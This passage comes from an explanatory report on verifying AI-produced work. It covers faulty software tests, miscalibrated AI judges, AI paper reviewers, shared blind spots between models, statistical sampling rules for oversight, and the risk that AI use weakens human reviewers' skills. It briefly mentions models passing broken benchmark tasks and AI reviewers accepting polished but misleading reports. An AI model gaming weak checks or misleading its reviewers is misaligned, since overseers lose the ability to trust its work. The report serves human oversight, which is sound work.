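Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally receive comments and revise, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half is out of date for current models. The tasks were also small, with human-written solutions that changed about 17 lines on average. Tests can miss more problems in longer changes, though newer models may write better code.

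### When the tests are faulty

Tests are code, and they can be wrong. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimated that about 30% of them were broken. Some tests were too strict or checked too little, and some instructions left out something the tests required or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% were sound, these models must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

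The audit compared AI agents with human engineers as inspectors of the tests. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined them, with a researcher making the final decision, and counted 200 as broken. Engineers, five per task, reviewed the same tasks and counted 249 as broken. The difference was largest for tests that checked too little, which the engineers chose as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

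This difference may arise because a test that is too strict leaves evidence, such as a good solution that failed. An inspector can find a missing test only by knowing what the program should do and noticing that nobody tested it. A firm has the same problem when it lets an agent write both the program and its tests, because an agent that has misunderstood the request will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its tests.

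### AI models as judges

No test can show whether a market report is convincing. Researchers and firms increasingly use another AI model to judge such work, because expert graders are slow and expensive.

Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to compare GDPval deliverables as their experts did. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The type of error the model makes also matters. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but a consistent preference for longer documents would give too high a score to a model that writes them. Patwardhan and colleagues call the grader experimental and still recommend human experts.

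An AI judge can also rank deliverables well and still be badly wrong about how many are good enough. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a paralegal who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or more means usable without edits. An AI judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two rank the summaries identically, but three of the paralegal's scores reach 7 and none of the judge's do.

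Lyu and Thompson compared 33 set-ups of AI judges, from six families of models, with workers' ratings of short written tasks from the same survey as *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. The workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the AI judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%, depending on the set-up. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the lowest scores on average, 3.2 points below the workers' on the nine-point scale. GPT-OSS-120B's average was the closest to the workers', only 0.12 points higher, but it accepted about 78% of answers because so many of its scores fell near the threshold.

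The AI judges were not very good at ranking answers either. When a worker rated one answer above another, the typical AI judge agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple statistical program that used only the words in the answers, and was trained on thousands of workers' ratings, agreed 64% of the time.

The workers aren't necessarily right, since many were not experts and a harsh AI judge may have detected faults that they missed. Each answer also had only one worker's rating, so some of the disagreement is due to chance. But a firm still can't rely on an AI judge's raw scores to estimate how much of its AI work its own staff would accept. It can adjust the scores to match a sample of its reviewers' ratings. In Lyu and Thompson's audit, this removed most of the average error, but the adjusted scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings.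 They could help to estimate an overall acceptance rate, but not to decide whether to accept a particular report. The firm would also have to repeat the adjustment for new models, since the Center for AI Safety's judge became far too lenient when the models changed.

### AI reviewers of scientific papers

AI models seem more useful when they have to point out specific faults, because a person can check each one. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the reviews were the journals' own, written by humans, and others came from three AI models with access to the papers' text, figures and code. The scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms on whether each was correct, how significant it was and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for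 it.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers raised more significant points than the best human reviewer but were wrong more often. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is too large to be easily explained by chance. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made almost nine on average. A reviewer limited to five points will probably leave out the trivial ones, so the limit may partly explain the AI reviewers' advantage in significance.

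About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct, so an author would gain something from an AI review even after three good human ones. But 14–18% of all the AI criticisms were wrong, and following every criticism would damage the paper. Most of the wrong ones came from limited knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material spread over a long paper and its supplementary files, or treating minor issues as serious. It takes a specialist to recognise a criticism that ignores the conventions of the field.

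An AI model's objection is worth checking even when experts have already approved the work, since some of the human solutions in *TheoPhysEval* turned out to contain errors.

### Why AI reviewers miss the same things

A second reviewer is most useful when they catch what the first one missed. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 60% of bad deliverables. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first missed, and together they catch 84%. If they tend to miss the same things, and the second catches only 20% of what the first missed, together they catch 68%.

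An AI model that reviews another model's report may miss the same things the first model missed. Developers train AI models on similar text with similar methods, so the reviewer may share the author's assumptions. It also often has the same files and brief. If nothing in the furniture maker's files mentions that customers cancel orders, the second model has little more reason than the first to question the orders column. Polished writing can also mislead AI reviewers, as it did when some of Greenblatt's accepted misleading reports.

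Kim and colleagues found signs of this similarity. When they compared criticisms of the same paper by two different AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of it, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. These percentages measure what reviewers noticed, but reviewers who notice the same things will probably also overlook the same things. Three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, although they commented on most of the same parts of the papers.

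One remedy is to use a reviewer from a different company, which probably helps, but less than one might hope. Zhang and colleagues required both GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve each Lean translation. Gemini approved 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had approved, partly because it was the more lenient of the two, so the second judge changed very little. The pair still agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. Comparing two versions of a short statement is a much narrower job than reviewing a report, so good results on it don't necessarily carry over.

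The reviewer also has to be good enough for the work it reviews. When GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54 of them. A closer review by newer AI models with access to Lean found that only four of the 54 were wrong. An older model may be cheaper, but people can spend most of their time on false alarms when it reviews work by a better one.

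Tools can help an AI model test its opinions. One AI reviewer in the study by Kim and colleagues suspected that a paper's simulation software would fail if some of its inputs became nearly identical. It ran the relevant code on such a case, and the code crashed. The crash is much stronger evidence than a general worry about reliability, and the paper's author can repeat the test. The longer prompt that reduced GPT-5's formatting errors on GDPval also relied on tools, raising the share of attempts in which the model looked at images of its files from 15% to 97%. But tools don't make up for missing knowledge. The agents in OpenAI's audit could run the tests and read the surrounding code, but they still flagged fewer broken tasks than the engineers did.

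A rubric can help by replacing "Is this report good?" with questions that have definite answers, such as "Does last year's revenue match the accounts?" Somebody still has to think of the question, and the reviewer needs the accounts to answer it. Rubrics also don't guarantee a sensible standard. Some of the 33 set-ups that Lyu and Thompson tested used rubrics, but the average scores of all 33 differed from the workers' by more than chance would explain. Showing a judge example ratings and several answers at once improved its ranking, but in one case it made the judge's average scores for tasks and occupations less accurate.

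### Matching the check to the work

| Check | Work it suits | What it leaves for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Mathematics, and software whose behaviour somebody can specify exactly | Whether the statement and its definitions mean what they should, and whether the written explanation is right |
| Software tests | Code, calculations and data with known right answers | Untested cases, faulty tests and how easy the work will be to maintain |
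| AI judge | Ranking several drafts or models | Whether a given draft is good enough to use |
| AI reviewer | Finding possible faults in reports, papers and code | Which criticisms are right, and what no reviewer noticed |

Many deliverables need more than one of these checks. For the furniture forecast, a script can check the totals against the accounts. An AI reviewer can list the forecast's assumptions, including the growth rate and the use of orders as a measure of sales. The sales manager can read this list in a few minutes and knows from experience that 5% growth is optimistic after a year in which customers cancelled $1.8 million of orders.

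## Deciding how much to check

A firm that receives hundreds of deliverables a week needs a standing rule for how much to check, whereas a sales manager who receives one forecast a year can decide how closely to read it when it arrives. The firm can have people check every deliverable, a random sample, only the ones that look doubtful, or none.

### What speaks for each rule

The cost of an error matters most. Let p be the chance that a deliverable is bad, d the reviewers' detection rate, L the loss if a bad deliverable goes out, F the cost of fixing one and C the cost of a review. Reviewing a deliverable pays on average if

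p × d × (L − F) > C.

On GDPval, a review cost about $86 and doing the task by hand cost $361. If 15% of deliverables are bad and reviewers catch half of them, checking everything saves money once a bad deliverable costs the firm more than about $1,500. If only 1% are bad, that threshold rises to about $17,600. Better AI therefore makes full checking harder to justify for routine work. But the furniture maker should still check its forecast, because it could buy timber for $1.9 million of furniture it can't sell.

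Errors also do more harm when nobody can undo them. Tomašev and colleagues give financial trades and deleted databases as examples, and argue that the amount of oversight should vary with the task. A firm can let an agent draft freely and require a person's approval only for the irreversible step.

Checking a random sample mostly measures quality and does little to protect clients. If reviewers read one deliverable in ten and catch 60% of the bad ones they read, 94% of all bad deliverables still go out. Sampling suits large numbers of similar tasks with minor or correctable errors, because a firm that finds a fault can fix the rest of the batch. It works poorly for varied work, since a reviewer who has read 50 invoices has learned little about how the agent handles contracts.

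Checking only flagged work saves a lot of time if the flags are good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 deliverables are bad, and an AI reviewer flags 200, including 40 of the bad ones. If people catch every bad deliverable among those 200, ten remain among the other 800, or 1.25%. If the flags were no better than chance, 40 would remain, or 5%. A firm can find out which case it is in only by checking some unflagged work too.

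Checking nothing is reasonable when a mistake would matter less than the time spent checking, or when the person who asked will notice it at once, as with a list of possible names for a garden bench. Firms can also drift towards checking nothing when reviewers can't keep up, as at the company that doubled its code changes.

### Letting experts' judgments set the threshold

If an AI reviewer scores each deliverable, somebody has to decide what score is high enough. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, developed a way to base this decision on experts' judgments.

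In the workflows studied, one model writes an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The first model can then revise its answer. A release rule sets the score an answer needs and the number of attempts allowed. The first answer to reach that score goes out without human review. If none does within the limit, the task goes to an expert.

The firm first runs a pilot. For each pilot task, it picks one of the possible thresholds at random and runs the workflow until an answer passes. An expert then judges whether that answer is acceptable. The pilot ends after a fixed number of judgments. For each rule, the firm counts the R judged answers that the rule would have released and the B errors among them, and calculates

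P(Bin(R, α) ≤ B).

The firm calculates the probability of finding B or fewer errors in R answers if the true error rate were exactly α, the limit it has set. A small probability is evidence that the true rate is lower. When a firm tests many rules for releasing tasks, a bad one is more likely to pass by luck, so each rule needs stronger evidence to qualify. Among the rules that qualify, the firm uses the one that released the largest share of tasks. If none qualifies, experts handle all the tasks.

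Cho and Sun prove that the chosen rule's error rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. In their case study they set α at 5% and δ at 10%, so at most one pilot in ten would lead a firm to choose a rule with an error rate above 5%. The guarantee applies to the average over released answers, not to any particular answer, and it counts trivial and ruinous errors equally.

The guarantee holds even if the verifier's scores are inaccurate, which is useful because AI judges' raw scores often are. But it holds only if the pilot tasks are independent of each other and come from the same mix as later tasks, and both models and their settings stay the same. The method also treats the experts' judgments as the truth, so if the experts miss half of the errors, a rule that seems to keep the error rate within 5% may have a rate close to 10%.

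The case study used 8,495 questions about companies' financial reports. One asked for the growth in a division's service sales in the year when its product sales were highest. No experts judged these answers during the study. Cho and Sun used the benchmark's own answers, corrected with the help of AI, in place of expert judgments. They repeated the procedure 30 times for each number of judgments, and these are the averages:

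| Judgments | Tasks released without review | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 24.2% | 1.2% |

The method usually chose a rule that required a perfect score, allowed ten attempts and released a quarter of the tasks. Few pilot answers got a perfect score, so by the paper's formulas only about 110 to 130 of the first 1,000 judgments concerned this rule. The rule would qualify with no errors in 120 judgments, but not with one. A rule with a true error rate of 1.2% has a 77% chance of at least one error in 120 answers, so even a good rule will usually fail at this stage. With 1,000 judgments, no rule qualified in 27 of the 30 repetitions.

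Cho and Sun also tried releasing an answer once the verifier had given it several high scores in a row. With thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, this released answers to 77–87% of tasks without any expert judgments, but 5.7–8.2% of those answers were wrong.

The number of judgments a firm needs depends heavily on how far the true error rate is below the limit. Halving that distance roughly quadruples the number. In a simulation with a limit of 10%, the method needed 600 judgments when the true error rate was 5%, and 16,300 when it was 9%. A firm with a mediocre AI system may therefore do better to improve it than to collect more judgments.

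If a judgment takes as long as a normal review, the time saved makes up for collecting 5,000 of them only after about 21,000 tasks (5,000 / 0.242). A firm that already reviews everything spends much less extra time, because it can collect many of the judgments during its normal work. The method is useless for the furniture maker's forecast, because that task comes up only once a year.

### What a clean sample shows

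A firm that has no scoring model can do a simpler version of the same calculation. Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen deliverables and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If reviewers find no errors in a sample of n items, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. That is 3% for a sample of 100 and 0.6% for a sample of 500. If they find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 4.7% for a sample of 100.

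This assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share d, the limit becomes 3/(dn). If they catch half, the limit doubles to 6% after 100 checks and 1.2% after 500. A firm can estimate d by slipping a few deliverables with known errors into the sample, as researchers did in the trials with doctors.

A low limit on the error rate can still allow many errors. After 500 clean checks, a firm that sends out 10,000 deliverables a month could still be sending out 60 bad ones. Sampling is also a poor defence against rare disasters. To show that fewer than one deliverable in 10,000 contains a ruinous error, reviewers would need about 30,000 clean checks. Preventing that error directly is usually more practical, for instance by capping the payments an agent can make.

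The count has to start again when the model changes. If a firm has 500 clean checks but did 400 of them before an update, only the other 100 count for the new version, and its limit is 3%. The new version is probably better on average, but it may be worse at the firm's particular task. Its mistakes may also be harder to see, as those of the best models were in the document-editing tests. Reviewers could then catch a smaller share of errors even if they work just as carefully.

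The count of clean checks must also restart for a new kind of task, for a similar reason. If only ten of the 500 clean checks were on contracts, the error rate for contracts could be as high as 26%. The earlier checks still provide some evidence, since a model that handles invoices well probably has some ability with contracts. Cho and Sun suggest that future methods could use such earlier results to reduce the number of new judgments, but their present guarantee doesn't take them into account.

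### Acne prescriptions in Utah and news stories in Norway

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

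If the doctor finds no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate is probably below 3%. After 500 with no errors found, it is probably below 0.6%, or 1.2% if the doctor catches only half of the errors. Whether that is good enough depends on what the errors are. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a wrong choice and keeps the cases similar enough for a sample to be informative. Reviewing decisions afterwards protects patients less than approving them beforehand, because a patient may start the treatment before the doctor finds a mistake. If Nolla changes its model after the 500th patient, the same reasoning implies that a doctor should go back to approving every prescription for a while.

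Norwegian newsrooms still check everything their AI system suggests. At VG, the country's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day (Trattner, 2026, *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*). A second model checks the suggestions first, and in October it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

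At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily, AI also writes short versions of the 15 to 20 stories that reporters publish each day. The paper's development editor estimates that reporters need between a few seconds and two minutes to check a short version of their own story, and an editor another minute or two. Writing one by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. About one in ten of the AI versions needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing main point. Without checks, the paper would publish one or two faulty versions a day, so if it checked a sample, it would soon find that it should keep checking them all.

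Nobody timed these checks, and Trattner's research centre receives money from Bergens Tidende and from the group that owns both papers. Still, the estimates help explain why a newspaper checks everything while a medical service plans to stop. Reporters already know what their stories say, so they can check a summary quickly. A doctor who reviews an acne prescription has to look at an unfamiliar patient's case, and if that took as long as a normal consultation, the AI would save the doctor no time. News stories also differ from day to day, and readers see a published mistake immediately.

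Human checking doesn't always improve the result. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK used AI and satellite pictures to map the loss of nature to construction. Anne Linn Kumano-Ensby, one of the project's leaders, said that human quality control added so much noise that the team had to clean it up (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026, *Advarer mot enkel KI-kontroll i gravejournalistikk*). Kumano-Ensby concluded that journalists have to understand such a project's methods before they can check its findings.

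### Who will be able to check in future

Every rule for how much to check, except checking nothing, relies on people who can recognise bad work. Most of them learned to do so by doing the work themselves, and AI now does much of that work for beginners.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a paper from Anthropic, tests this concern in programming. In the experiment, 52 mostly junior software engineers did a task with Trio, a programming library they had never used, and half of them had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill that reviewers need most. The engineers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

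Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Participants chose their own approach, so the more interested ones may have asked better questions. The quiz came right after the task, so it doesn't measure how much anyone would remember a month later.

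Yao summarises a larger experiment in high school mathematics. It gives better evidence that the type of help matters, because the researchers controlled which type students received. Students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades during practice but 17% lower grades in an exam without AI. Students whose AI tutor gave hints also did better during practice, and their exam grades were not lower.

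More experienced professionals may learn from AI that does most of the drafting. In a three-month trial, the economist David Autor and six Google employees randomly gave an AI drafting tool to two-thirds of 133 patent lawyers. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that after 90 days, lawyers with the tool wrote drafts that were 0.38 standard deviations better than those of lawyers without it. All the lawyers then had to review a patent without AI. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that senior lawyers who had used the tool showed better judgment than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them had strong scores and more had weak ones.

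Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that only lawyers who already had "foundational mental models" improved their underlying skills. He may be right, but the evidence about junior lawyers is thin. Only 24 junior lawyers took the test without AI, and seven of those came from the group without the tool, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. Google, which made the tool, also paid for the study.

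Yao's own study covers years instead of months, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick retries. Among users who had not reached the finals of two international contests that ban AI, those with stronger signs improved slightly less after ChatGPT's release. Each additional standard deviation on Yao's measure of these signs was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points (6% of the average gain). Finalists showed no clear difference. Recent entrants who reached the university finals tended to score higher there if their practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern, although this result is borderline (p = 0.055).

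Yao suggests that the contests' qualifying rounds exclude people who let AI do their practice and admit those who practise with its help. The data fit this, but other explanations are possible. Good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, so the signs of AI use may partly reflect skill. The change in practice habits also did not clearly coincide with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

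Several studies have found that studying with AI can improve later performance without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had studied with AI did better in a test without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, puts the initial gain at 0.27 standard deviations and reports that students who used AI to explain concepts gained most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. It also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

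Law students have also benefited. Midwest Frontier AI describes a trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota, in which some used AI from the start of a project and others only for final editing. Those who used it from the start did better work faster, and Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that using AI early could help even in later stages done without it. But those stages were part of the same project, so the students may have benefited from their better early work without becoming better lawyers. Yao mentions more direct evidence from a call centre, where workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it.

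These results conflict less than they seem to. People tend to learn when they use AI for explanations and hints but keep working on the problem themselves, and they learn less when they delegate the problem. A firm that delegates most of its junior work to AI will therefore probably train fewer people who can check that work, unless it gives junior staff other practice.

Existing experts may also lose skill. Yao cites a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterward. If AI also weakens other reviewers, their detection rate falls without anyone noticing, and the limit a firm calculated from its clean samples becomes too optimistic. Regularly planting known errors in the sample would reveal the decline.

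In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. The participants said they decide whether to use AI mainly by whether they can check the result. One uses it only for "things I already know how to do". That rule is sensible for someone with a skill to protect, but it works only if they have other opportunities to learn. Bastos and Ribeiro also found that participants tended to deny depending on AI themselves, so they may follow the rule less strictly than they say.

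The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a proposal for medical training in which students first become competent without AI, then learn how far to trust it, and only then use it under supervision. By its own account, the proposal has no direct evidence from medical training. An employer could similarly have junior staff do some tasks by hand before they see the AI's version. This would slow the work down, but the staff would have their own answer to compare with the AI's, as a reporter does when checking a summary.
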